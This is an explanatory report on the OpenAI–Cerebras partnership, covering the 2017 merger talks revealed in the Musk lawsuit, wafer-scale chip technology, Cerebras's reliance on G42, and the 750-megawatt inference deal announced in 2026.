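# How the OpenAI–Cerebras partnership came about, 2017 to 2026

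## Who are OpenAI and Cerebras, and what does one sell the other?

Cerebras Systems, a Californian company that makes computer chips about the size of a dinner plate, supplies computing capacity to OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On January 14, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity in stages through 2028 to make its AI models respond faster. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) that the deal was worth more than $10 billion. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in May before selling shares to the public, gives a figure of more than $20 billion.

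### The two companies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) named as co-chairs Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI, and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever became research director. Donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. They planned to publish their research and share any patents, and their statement did not mention making or owning chips. Altman is now OpenAI's chief executive. Musk left the board in 2018, and Sutskever left the company in 2024. Sachin Katti, who works on OpenAI's computing infrastructure, spoke for the company when it announced the Cerebras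 deal.

Cerebras is almost the same age as OpenAI. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, had co-founded SeaMicro, a server maker that the chip company AMD bought in 2012. Feldman and his four co-founders (Gary Lauterbach, Sean Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker) date their idea for Cerebras to 2015, and BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) gives that as the founding year, but they did not incorporate the company until April 2016. They were betting that AI would need its own kind of processor rather than an adaptation of an existing design.

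In the prospectus, Cerebras's founders write that the company delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, mostly to a handful of customers in supercomputing and the life sciences. Revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025. The OpenAI agreement is worth more than $20 billion, about forty times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. When the deal became public, Cerebras (2026) wrote that the two companies' teams had met frequently since 2017.

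### Training, inference and the wait for an answer

Developers train an AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Running the finished model to produce answers for users is called inference. Cerebras sells machines for both training and inference, and OpenAI's order is for inference.

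Language models handle text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. A model first processes the whole prompt, largely in one go, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the time needed grows with the length of the answer. The two steps put different demands on hardware, so different machines can do them. In the system that NVIDIA (2026) and Cerebras announced in December 2026, Nvidia's chips process the prompt and Cerebras's generate the answer.

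Latency is the delay between sending a request and getting the answer. An answer of 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words, takes a minute to generate at 50 tokens per second and four seconds at 750. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's website, reports a maximum of 750 tokens per second for an OpenAI model running on Cerebras's systems.

A person reading a short reply may not care much about the difference, since either speed is faster than most people read. But newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and the user waits for those intermediate tokens too. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, repeats this process at each step. If a task takes twenty steps of 3,000 tokens each, the slower machine needs twenty minutes and the faster one eighty seconds, not counting the time other software takes between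 steps.

Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers designed these chips to draw images, which requires many small calculations at once, and AI models require the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia dominates the market, with about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Cerebras set out to sell an alternative to GPUs.

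### A chip made from a whole wafer

Chipmakers build circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 300 millimeters across. They repeat the same rectangular pattern across the disc, then cut it into separate chips. One wafer holds 72 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, according to Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025). Large AI models need many GPUs at once, so data center engineers connect them with cables and switches. Moving data between chips is slower and takes more power than moving it within one.

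Cerebras does not cut the wafer into separate chips. During manufacture, it adds wiring across the lines where the saw would have cut, connecting the neighboring rectangles into a single processor. The company calls the resulting square, 215 millimeters on each side, the wafer-scale engine, or WSE. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such chips, lists the third-generation WSE-3 as having 900,000 cores (the small units that do the calculating) and 44 gigabytes of memory on the same piece of silicon. The WSE-3 generates tokens quickly mainly because its fast memory is right beside the cores.

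The idea of a wafer-scale chip is old, and its advantages were never much in dispute, but defects made it hard to build. Every wafer has some microscopic flaws, and the bigger the chip, the more likely it is to contain one. Cerebras works with a rate of one defect per 1,000 square millimeters, the reported figure for the process used by its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. If flaws fall at random at that rate, a little under half of all H100-sized chips have none. A WSE-3 has 46 on average, and the chance of a perfect one is practically zero, so a wafer-scale chip has to work despite its flaws.

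Cerebras limits the damage from defects by making its cores tiny. Each is about 0.05 square millimeters, roughly 1% of the area of a core on Nvidia's H100. When testing finds a defect, the system shuts off the affected core, sends data around it through other connections and brings in a spare from nearby. The 46 expected flaws then disable only about 2 square millimeters of silicon. On a wafer of H100-sized chips, the company calculates, 59 flaws would disable 361 square millimeters, or 164 times as much. Nvidia uses the same method with larger cores. An H100 has 144, of which 132 are active in the product that customers buy, while the WSE-3 has 970,000, of which 900,000 are active.

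The 164-fold advantage is a rough estimate from an interested party. It treats the whole chip as cores, but memory, controllers and wiring may take up half the area and need their own protection. Cerebras concedes that a cluster of flaws can still ruin a whole wafer. The reserve of 70,000 cores is also far more than 46 isolated defects would require, so the simple calculation can't fully explain how many wafers turn out usable. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) reaches the same figure, but it uses the same defect rate and chip counts, so it is a weak check. There is better evidence that the method works well enough to sell, since Cerebras has brought three generations of the chip to market and its hardware sales came to $358 million in 2025.

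Cerebras has since added a faster version, the WSE-3 Turbo, which has the same area and number of cores. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* describes the CS-4, a system that holds three WSE-3 Turbos.

### What OpenAI buys, and why in megawatts

OpenAI buys computing capacity from Cerebras rather than chips to install itself. Cerebras hosts the equipment, Bloomberg reported, citing the companies' joint statement. For Cerebras, the deal changed the type of business it did as well as the scale. About 70% of its 2025 revenue came from selling hardware and the rest from cloud and other services. Cerebras warned investors in its prospectus that it was still in the early stages of the cloud business, which requires a lot of data center space and capital.

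The companies expressed the size of the order in megawatts, or millions of watts of electric power. They were following the data center industry, where operators usually describe a building by the power it draws rather than its floor area, as the Institute for Progress' *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024) explains. A large data center at that time drew 100 megawatts or more, about as much as 75,000 homes. The order's 750 megawatts would power seven or eight data centers that each draw 100 megawatts.

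Companies measure computing capacity in power partly because electricity is often the scarcest thing a data center needs. An operator can replace the chips in a building much more easily than it can get a bigger grid connection. Power also allows some comparison between very different machines. A count of chips would be useless here because one Cerebras chip takes up a whole wafer, while an H100 takes up a small part of one.

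Megawatts measure electrical power, which is a poor guide to how much computing a data center can do. Cooling and other equipment use part of the power. In 2024, the average large data center drew a little over 1.5 watts for every watt its computers used, while Google's drew 1.1. When OpenAI and Cerebras announced their deal, neither said whether the 750 megawatts was the total draw of the buildings or that of the computers alone. If it is the total, the computers would get about 500 megawatts at the average ratio and 680 at Google's. If it is the computers alone, the buildings would need correspondingly more.

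Two systems that use the same amount of power can generate very different numbers of tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks this, and its *Tokens per megawatt* defines the measure as tokens per second for each megawatt of utility power, including cooling. The comparison has to hold response speed constant, because a system that serves each user faster may serve fewer users in total. OpenAI was paying for speed, so a megawatt of Cerebras capacity is not interchangeable with a megawatt of GPUs.

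Epoch AI estimates that the computation leading AI chips do per watt doubles about every 2.7 years. If Cerebras improves at close to that pace, the systems it installs for OpenAI in 2028 will do considerably more computation per megawatt than those it installs in 2026. Megawatts also don't measure how heavily OpenAI will use the systems.

### Timeline

- **December 11, 2015:** Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others announce OpenAI.
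- **April 2016:** Feldman and his co-founders incorporate Cerebras.
- **2017:** OpenAI considers a merger with Cerebras.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases its gpt-oss models; by Feldman's account, talks on a supply contract begin.
- **December 2025:** OpenAI and Cerebras sign their contract, the Master Relationship Agreement.
- **January 14, 2026:** The companies announce the 750-megawatt deal.
- **May 2026:** Cerebras goes public at $185 a share.
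- **August 13, 2026:** OpenAI previews Ultrafast, a service tier that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras systems.
- **October 2026:** Altman calls Cerebras a close partner after OpenAI's choice of Nvidia GPUs for GPT-6.1 Sol's Ultrafast mode sends Cerebras shares down, reports 杨, in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*.
- **December 1, 2026:** Cerebras and Nvidia announce a multiyear collaboration.
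- **December 4, 2026:** Cerebras shares fall almost 18% after a report that OpenAI is behind its revenue target, according to Prior (2026), in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*.

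## Why did OpenAI consider merging with Cerebras in 2017, and why did it not happen?

OpenAI's leaders wanted Cerebras in 2017 because they believed computing power would decide who built advanced AI first, and Google had far more of it than they did. They discussed a merger in July and a purchase, possibly by Musk's car company Tesla, in September. In their published messages, they don't explain why they dropped the idea. The most likely reason is that the deal depended on a new for-profit company, and the founders fell out over who would control that company.

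### The messages that mention Cerebras

Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024. He accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Some of the founders' old messages came out in court filings, and OpenAI published others in its defense.

Four of the messages from 2017 mention Cerebras by name, and all four are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation. OpenAI (2024) included three of them in a post arguing that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit OpenAI.

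| Date in 2017 | From and to | On Cerebras |
|---|---|---|
| July 12 | Email from Sutskever to Musk and Brockman | Exclusive access to Cerebras's hardware would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors |
| July 13 | Text from Brockman to Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI | Brockman and Musk had talked "a bit" about a "reverse merger" |
| July 20 | Email from Sutskever to Musk and Brockman | Coming tasks: "Negotiate merger terms with Cerebras" and "More due diligence with Cerebras" |
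| September 20 | Email from Sutskever to Musk and Altman, signed by Sutskever and Brockman | Any purchase would probably go through Tesla, which worried Sutskever |

Due diligence is the checking that a buyer does on a company before a deal.

The four messages are limited evidence, because each side had reason to release what helped its case and none is to or from anyone at Cerebras. The founders also kept the most important part out of writing. On July 12 Sutskever told Musk there was "a structural idea" for getting exclusive access to the hardware, "best to discuss on a call."

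### Why a research laboratory wanted a chip company

In early 2017 OpenAI was training software to play Dota 2, a competitive video game. Brockman testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the team had started with 16 processor cores and doubled the number every week, and that the software became twice as good each time, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did," he said.

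Sutskever told Musk in an update on June 12, 2017, that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk replied the next day that they should work out the cheapest way to stop computing power from being a constraint.

In the July 12 email, Sutskever argued that neural networks, the basic method behind modern AI, had been the right idea for decades and had lacked only fast enough computers. AI breakthroughs, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If training takes longer, researchers lose track of the experiment and can't improve on it, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover. Sutskever accepted that researchers still lacked several key ideas for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning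 AI that matches people across a very broad range of tasks. But he expected them to find those ideas once they had the machines to run the experiments.

By this reasoning, OpenAI was badly placed. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600. He wanted to increase that to 5,000 as soon as possible, but Google Brain would still have had about 20 times as many.

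Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years, as companies built chips designed for the purpose. If he was right, a little over two years of improvement would offset Google Brain's entire lead in GPUs, provided that Google didn't get the new chips too. He therefore wanted exclusive access to them, not just early access.

Sutskever compared the Cerebras design with a four-chip card that someone, whose name is blacked out in the published email, had offered to build within two years. He thought the card would roughly equal the third generation of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, and put OpenAI on an almost equal footing with Google. The Cerebras design was "far ahead of both of these," he wrote, adding the condition "if they're real." Cerebras was little more than a year old and had yet to deliver a system. Sutskever was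 also optimistic about robotics, predicting in the same email that it would be "completely solved" within three years.

In 2017, Sutskever wanted Cerebras's hardware for training and experiments, while OpenAI's 2026 order is for inference. OpenAI had no chatbot and no large user base in 2017.

None of the messages explains why the founders preferred a merger to an exclusive supply contract. One plausible reason is that an exclusive contract would have prevented Cerebras from selling to anyone else. A start-up would want a great deal of money for that, and its investors might reasonably prefer to sell the whole company or take a share in a combined one.

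OpenAI did not have much money. Sutskever estimated that expanding to 5,000 GPUs would cost up to $18 million over the next year, including running costs. Musk was donating $5 million a quarter, according to OpenAI lawyer William Savitt's opening statement, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A year of Musk's donations would barely have covered the GPUs, leaving little for a chip company. Sutskever thought that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. OpenAI gave a higher figure in a March 2024 statement, recalling that the founders had expected to need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

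### A merger that needed a for-profit company

As a nonprofit, OpenAI could own a business, but it would have had difficulty paying for Cerebras. It had no shares to offer Cerebras's owners in place of cash, and it could not promise a return to investors who might have put up the cash.

The founders began discussing a change to OpenAI's structure at the same time as the merger. Brockman met Musk on July 13. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 post that at this meeting "we proposed an idea to merge with a hardware startup," so the proposal seems to have come from Brockman and Sutskever's side rather than Musk's. Brockman texted Zilis afterward that the conversation had moved on to OpenAI's structure. Musk had said that a nonprofit was the right choice early on but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

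Brockman called the idea a "reverse merger." The term usually refers to a private company going public by combining with a listed one and taking over its listing. Neither OpenAI nor Cerebras was listed, so he presumably meant something looser. The text contains no details, but he may have meant that OpenAI's researchers would move into Cerebras, which already had the shares and investors that OpenAI lacked.

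Brockman wrote that the talk about structure was "independent of cerebras" and that he and Sutskever had several reasons for their view, so it would be too strong to conclude that OpenAI's leaders wanted a for-profit in order to get Cerebras. But the two plans soon became hard to separate. On July 20 Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" directly above the two Cerebras items on his agenda. The next day Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and then become an "AI research + hardware for-profit." He didn't name a hardware company, but Cerebras was the only one on Sutskever's agenda.

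The hardware plan also made Brockman and Sutskever more dependent on Musk. In late August they discussed their doubts about the new company with Zilis, who sent Musk a summary. They were confident they could build the software but not the hardware, and hoped Musk would spend some of his time on the hardware. They also wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the start, because they thought the data center alone would cost that much. So they needed Musk's experience and his access to money while trying to limit his power over the company.

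That negotiation went badly. Brockman testified, as Lopatto and Lawler reported, that Altman suggested in August that he, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever split the equity equally, and that Musk refused. By early September, according to texts between Brockman and Zilis, Musk wanted 50 to 60%. On September 13 he emailed Sutskever a plan for the board in which he would appoint four directors, the other three founders would have one seat each, and the board would grow to 12 or more. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." Two days later the new company was registered on his instructions as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

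The two sides still disagreed in 2026 about how long Musk had meant to keep control. Musk told jurors that his majority stake was supposed to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Altman testified that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, Axios reported. Musk's September 13 email supports his claim that he intended to dilute his control, but he gave no date in it, and his co-founders objected to the lack of a firm limit.

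On September 20, in the last email to mention Cerebras, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they objected to the proposed structure because it gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk replied nine minutes later that "Discussions are over" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made a firm commitment to stay. On September 22, Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Later that day she relayed a message from Altman that almost everyone at OpenAI now knew there would be no for-profit.

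### Would Tesla have bought Cerebras?

Sutskever raised the Tesla question on September 20 as one of "a few smaller concerns." If OpenAI decided to buy Cerebras, he wrote, "my strong sense is that it'll be done through Tesla." He asked why they should use Tesla if they could also do it from within OpenAI. Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission, he wrote, so the result might not be the best one for OpenAI.

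The worry makes sense because if Tesla had owned Cerebras, Tesla would have held the exclusive access to chips that was the purpose of the deal. Tesla's directors, who answered to its shareholders, would have decided where the chips went. If chips were scarce and Tesla's own cars or an outside customer promised a better return than OpenAI's research, the directors would have had good reason to put OpenAI second.

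Brockman and Sutskever had some experience of this. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) recounts that in early 2017 Musk had asked for a team from OpenAI to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Both men worked on it with two colleagues, one of whom, Andrej Karpathy, then left OpenAI to work for Tesla.

Some press reports make the Tesla plan sound firmer than it was. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI execs mused over Cerebras acquisition in 2017* presents the Tesla route as Sutskever's suggestion, but he was arguing against it. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras* describes a plan for OpenAI and Tesla to do the deal together, but Sutskever wrote only about what he expected to happen "in the event we decide to buy Cerebras." He did not say who had proposed using Tesla. Musk, who ran Tesla, is the obvious candidate, but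 he does not mention the idea in any published message.

Tesla did have one great advantage. It could raise money by selling new shares on the stock market, while OpenAI had to ask for donations. In notes dated November 6, 2017, Brockman wrote that Musk claimed he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week. The same notes put OpenAI's needs for all of 2018 at no more than $150 million.

After the September break, Musk proposed a different deal, in which OpenAI would merge into Tesla. It would start with a budget of $1 billion a year, according to Brockman's testimony as reported by Lopatto (2026). The other founders refused. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that by November 2017 they were worried Musk would build a competitor inside Tesla whatever they did. Altman still saw one possible benefit. Brockman recorded him saying of Musk, "maybe he'll get the hardware built inside of tesla." Altman may have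 meant Cerebras's design, the four-chip card or something else.

### Brockman's testimony about the merger

The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Because the case was decided on timing, the verdict did not settle whose account of 2017 was right.

The most direct testimony about the merger comes from an unsigned Glitchwire article, *What OpenAI Saw in Cerebras*, which is a weak source. It reports that Brockman, asked about the plan, called Cerebras's future chips "the compute we thought we were going to need." By this account, the founders thought they could reach AGI if they had exclusive access to the chips and built large data centers around them. Brockman also said that Musk was open to a deal.

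According to the article, Brockman argued in a 2017 email that exclusive access to Cerebras's hardware would give OpenAI an overwhelming advantage over Google, but the published messages from that year include no such email from him. Sutskever used the phrases "exclusive access" and "overwhelming hardware advantage" in his July 12 email, so the writer may have paraphrased him and confused the two men. Or Brockman may have written a similar email that only the court saw.

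Even so, the testimony about motive is believable because it matches what Sutskever wrote in 2017, long before there was a lawsuit or a supply contract to defend. There is less evidence for the claim about Musk. Brockman's July 13 text mentions that he and Musk discussed the merger, but not what Musk thought of it. Brockman was also not a neutral witness on Cerebras, since he held about 78,000 of its shares and Altman about 89,000, according to Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving*.

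Savitt told jurors in his opening statement that Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI and merge it with Tesla, and that Musk's real concern was beating Google. Local News Matters reported that Brockman described a series of "intense" discussions in the fall of 2017 about how to raise more money. These accounts support the general picture of founders who were short of money and worried about Google, but they don't cover what happened between OpenAI and Cerebras.

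### How far the talks got

Sutskever's agenda for July 20 lists "more" checking of Cerebras, so OpenAI had already done some by then. Negotiating merger terms was still to come. Two months later, he was writing about a purchase that was still undecided. The published messages contain no offer, price or draft agreement, and they don't show how Cerebras's founders felt about the idea. Data Center Dynamics also found it unclear how far the discussions had gone. The two sides may have discussed terms in August or early September, but nothing published shows that they did.

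The for-profit negotiations collapsed between September 20 and 22, and this probably ended the merger plan too, though that is an inference. The founders had planned the two together, and the for-profit was to be the company that did both research and hardware. Without it, OpenAI had nothing to offer Cerebras's owners except cash, which Musk had just announced he would stop providing. None of the published messages from the rest of the year mention Cerebras by name. Glitchwire gives the same explanation, that the plan failed because Musk wanted control and the others didn't trust him to give it up. It cites no testimony for this, and Tom's Hardware notes that the court filings do not give a reason.

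Tesla could have bought Cerebras without any new OpenAI company, so the collapse does not fully explain why that purchase did not happen. The documented obstacle to it is Sutskever's objection, which Brockman co-signed, but they had no power to stop Tesla from buying a chip company. Musk must therefore have lost interest, had other priorities or never been serious about it. There is a little evidence that he had other priorities. When Brockman and Sutskever asked Zilis in October whether a for-profit with Musk was still possible, she said it might be, but not for another six to nine months. According to OpenAI, this was partly so that he could concentrate on increasing production of Tesla's Model 3.

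Doubts about the technology may also have played a part. Sutskever's "if they're real" shows that he was not yet convinced in July, and the results of the due diligence have never become public. OpenAI also needed computers immediately, and Cerebras's first deliveries were more than two years away. If the due diligence revealed a delay close to that long, it would have weakened the case for a merger, even among people who admired the design. But no published message records a negative finding, and in September Sutskever was still treating a purchase as possible.

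Cerebras may also have turned OpenAI down. Its founders had started the company only the year before, and a merger would have tied it to a single customer that had 55 employees and relied on donations. This is speculation, but the messages come from only one side of the talks and would look much the same if Cerebras had refused.

OpenAI remained interested in special hardware after the merger plan ended. On January 31, 2018, Brockman sent Musk a list of three things that OpenAI had to build over the next three years. He listed custom AI hardware ahead of a massive data center and the best software team. He gave an example of such hardware, but its name is blacked out in the published version. Musk left OpenAI's board the following month.

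## What happened between the 2017 talks and the summer of 2025?

For the first two of these eight years, Cerebras had no working chip to sell. By the time it did, OpenAI had made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and was building its models on Nvidia GPUs. Cerebras found few buyers until G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, began placing large orders. In August 2024, Cerebras first offered an inference service like the one OpenAI later bought. Cerebras says the two companies' teams met frequently throughout, but only one dated contact between 2018 and mid-2025 has become public.

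### OpenAI's computers came through Microsoft

After the merger plan ended, OpenAI still needed far more computing power than its donors could pay for. It had worked with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, since 2016, and had also used Google's and Amazon's, according to GeekWire. In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider, and that the two companies would develop new supercomputers together. The investment was more than 50 times the $18 million that Sutskever had wanted to spend on GPUs two years earlier.

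From 2020, OpenAI developed its models on a Microsoft supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT-owner OpenAI is exploring making its own AI chips* (2023). That was twice as many GPUs as Sutskever had asked for in 2017, and OpenAI got access to them without buying a chip company.

The Microsoft deal probably did not forbid OpenAI from buying chips elsewhere. In the same year, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on chips from a start-up called Rain AI once they were available, DatacenterDynamics reported, citing Wired. Altman had invested more than $1 million in Rain, which, like Cerebras, wanted to do calculations close to the chip's memory. The letter was not binding, and OpenAI never bought any of the chips. Rain eventually almost shut down, and OpenAI bought some of its patents, according to The Information. OpenAI was evidently still interested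 in unusual chips, but it spent very little on them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon it could not get enough GPUs. Altman complained publicly about the shortage and the "eye-watering" cost of running the company's products. Reuters quoted an estimate by Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon that each ChatGPT query cost about 4 cents. Rasgon calculated that if ChatGPT grew to a tenth of the scale of Google search, it would need about $48 billion worth of GPUs at the start and another $16 billion worth of chips every year. People familiar with OpenAI's plans told Reuters that since at least 2022 the company had discussed designing its own chip, working more closely with Nvidia and other chipmakers, and finding suppliers besides Nvidia.

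In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position and accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI now had to give Microsoft the chance to supply that capacity before turning to anyone else. The change became public along with Stargate, a data center venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank (NBC San Diego, 2025). Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training rather than the inference that OpenAI would order from Cerebras.

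Feldman says the talks with Cerebras began about seven months later. The timing suggests that exclusivity had been an obstacle but doesn't prove it, since Microsoft could always have installed Cerebras machines in its own data centers and rented them to OpenAI.

### A working chip with few buyers

Cerebras took five years and about $500 million to deliver its first system, Feldman told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, according to an automatic transcript in StationLM's *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip* (2026). Podcast Digest's *The Story Behind Cerebras' $63 Billion IPO*, a less reliable, machine-written summary of another interview, says Cerebras spent $8 million a month from 2017 to mid-2019 while Feldman repeatedly told his board that he could not build the chip. It says the chip finally worked in the summer of 2019.

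If those figures are right, OpenAI was lucky that the merger fell through. Between September 2017 and the summer of 2019, Cerebras would have spent roughly $170 million without producing a usable chip, far more than Musk had been donating to OpenAI.

The next problem was finding customers. In the letter that opens the 2026 prospectus, Cerebras's founders call the years after their first deliveries in 2020 "The Wrong Time" because "the market wasn't ready." They write that few people knew how to train large AI models and that GPUs were not yet the bottleneck. Cerebras sold about 12 first-generation machines and 300 second-generation ones, according to Podcast Digest. Twelve Cerebras chips contain about as much silicon as 680 H100-sized chips, so the entire first generation was small compared with the 10,000 GPUs in OpenAI's Microsoft supercomputer.

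The early buyers were mostly laboratories that already used supercomputers. In August 2021, the Wired article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible* listed among them two US national laboratories (Argonne and Lawrence Livermore), the drug companies GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca, and what Feldman called "military intelligence" organizations. Mike Demler, a chip analyst at the Linley Group, told Wired that the technology was impressive but made sense only for training the very largest models. Some companies that might want to train such models were already designing their own chips. Cerebras had also not published any benchmark results, so buyers had little independent evidence of its chips' speed.

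OpenAI was one of the few organizations training very large models, and computing power had been its bottleneck since at least 2017. The founders' explanation therefore fits the market as a whole better than it fits OpenAI.

Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) give a less flattering explanation for Cerebras's slow start in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*. Until about six months before the article came out in May 2026, they and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis had thought the wafer-scale design had technical weaknesses despite its bold innovations. Memory is an obvious candidate, since Feldman acknowledged on Odd Lots that the fast memory Cerebras uses can't store much in a given area. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had around 160 billion parameters by Wired's count, which would take up 320 gigabytes at two bytes each. Just storing them would require eight WSE-3s, which hold 44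 gigabytes each.

Cerebras had an answer to this by 2021. It sold a separate memory unit, MemoryX, that could hold part of a model outside the chip, and a system, SwarmX, that connected many chips. Cerebras claimed that the combination could run a model with 120 trillion parameters, but Feldman told Wired that the company had tested this only with made-up parameters, since nobody had trained a model that big.

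### G42 and the inference cloud

G42 was the customer that made Cerebras a sizable business. According to Podcast Digest, Feldman called G42 "the bridge" because its order of about $1 billion let Cerebras expand its supply chain and test its machines in much larger clusters than it could afford to build on its own. Cerebras also trained models for G42.

The table shows how much of Cerebras's revenue came from Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which Cerebras treats as a related party of G42 in its accounts. The losses for 2022 and 2023 and G42's share for 2023 come from Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses*, and the other reported figures come from the 2026 prospectus. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

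| Year | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Share from G42 and MBZUAI | Revenue from all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | –$177.7 million | No figure | No figure |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | –$127.2 million | 83% (G42) | About $13 million |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | –$481.6 million | 85% (G42) | About $44 million |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | +$237.8 million | 86% (G42 24%, MBZUAI 62%) | About $71 million |

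G42's share of revenue fell sharply in 2025, but the university made up the difference, so Cerebras was no less dependent on Abu Dhabi. The 2025 profit is also misleading, because excluding stock-based pay and changes in the value of a forward contract, Cerebras lost $75.7 million, up from $21.8 million in 2024 on the same basis.

Revenue from customers other than G42 grew, but from a very low base. It was $13 million in 2023, less than Cerebras's total revenue in 2022. Unless G42 was already a large customer in 2022, sales to others fell in the year after ChatGPT came out.

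In May 2024, G42 committed to buying $1.43 billion of Cerebras products by March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Many of these purchases were delayed or didn't happen. Across 2024 and 2025, Cerebras's revenue from G42 and MBZUAI was about $685 million, less than half of the commitment. Some of the rest may be orders that G42 had paid for but Cerebras had not yet counted as revenue.

Cerebras launched its inference cloud in August 2024. Until then it had mainly sold machines, which customers had to install and run. The cloud let a software company send prompts to a model on Cerebras's systems and pay for the tokens it used. This was much closer to what OpenAI would need, but many of the early cloud customers were start-ups, and contracts were typically short or based on usage.

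The founders write that demand changed with ChatGPT and that inference use "exploded" by early 2025, once models had become good enough for everyday work. This is a believable description of the market, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI did not order from Cerebras in 2023, when it was short of chips and looking at alternatives to Nvidia.

The delay was most likely due to Cerebras's lack of an inference service and Microsoft's exclusivity. Before August 2024, OpenAI would have needed another company to host Cerebras machines, most naturally Microsoft, but big cloud companies were not buying them. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer*, an analysis of Cerebras's 2024 accounts, noted how little these companies and government agencies had spent on its systems. By the end of January 2025, Cerebras had its cloud and Microsoft had given up exclusivity,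 so these two reasons could account for all but about seven months of the eight years.

### The first attempt to go public

Cerebras filed confidentially for a share sale in August 2024 and published its prospectus on September 30. Bloomberg (2024) described the company as fast-growing but still relatively small. Sales in the first half of 2024 were $136.4 million, up from $8.7 million a year earlier, and G42 accounted for 87% of them. The company lost $66.6 million in the same period.

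G42 had also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras stock by April 2025, which would give it a stake of more than 5%, according to GovCon Wire (2024). The two companies had voluntarily notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. By October 2024, the review looked likely to delay the listing. Cerebras and G42 then changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and argued that this made a review unnecessary.

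The CFIUS review took longer than Cerebras had hoped and delayed its listing for months. People familiar with the matter had expected approval in 2024. G42 was eventually free to buy its shares, but reports differ on how the review ended. CNBC reported, in a story carried by NBC Miami, that Cerebras had obtained clearance from the committee. EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*, citing the prospectus, reported that the switch to non-voting shares had made clearance unnecessary.

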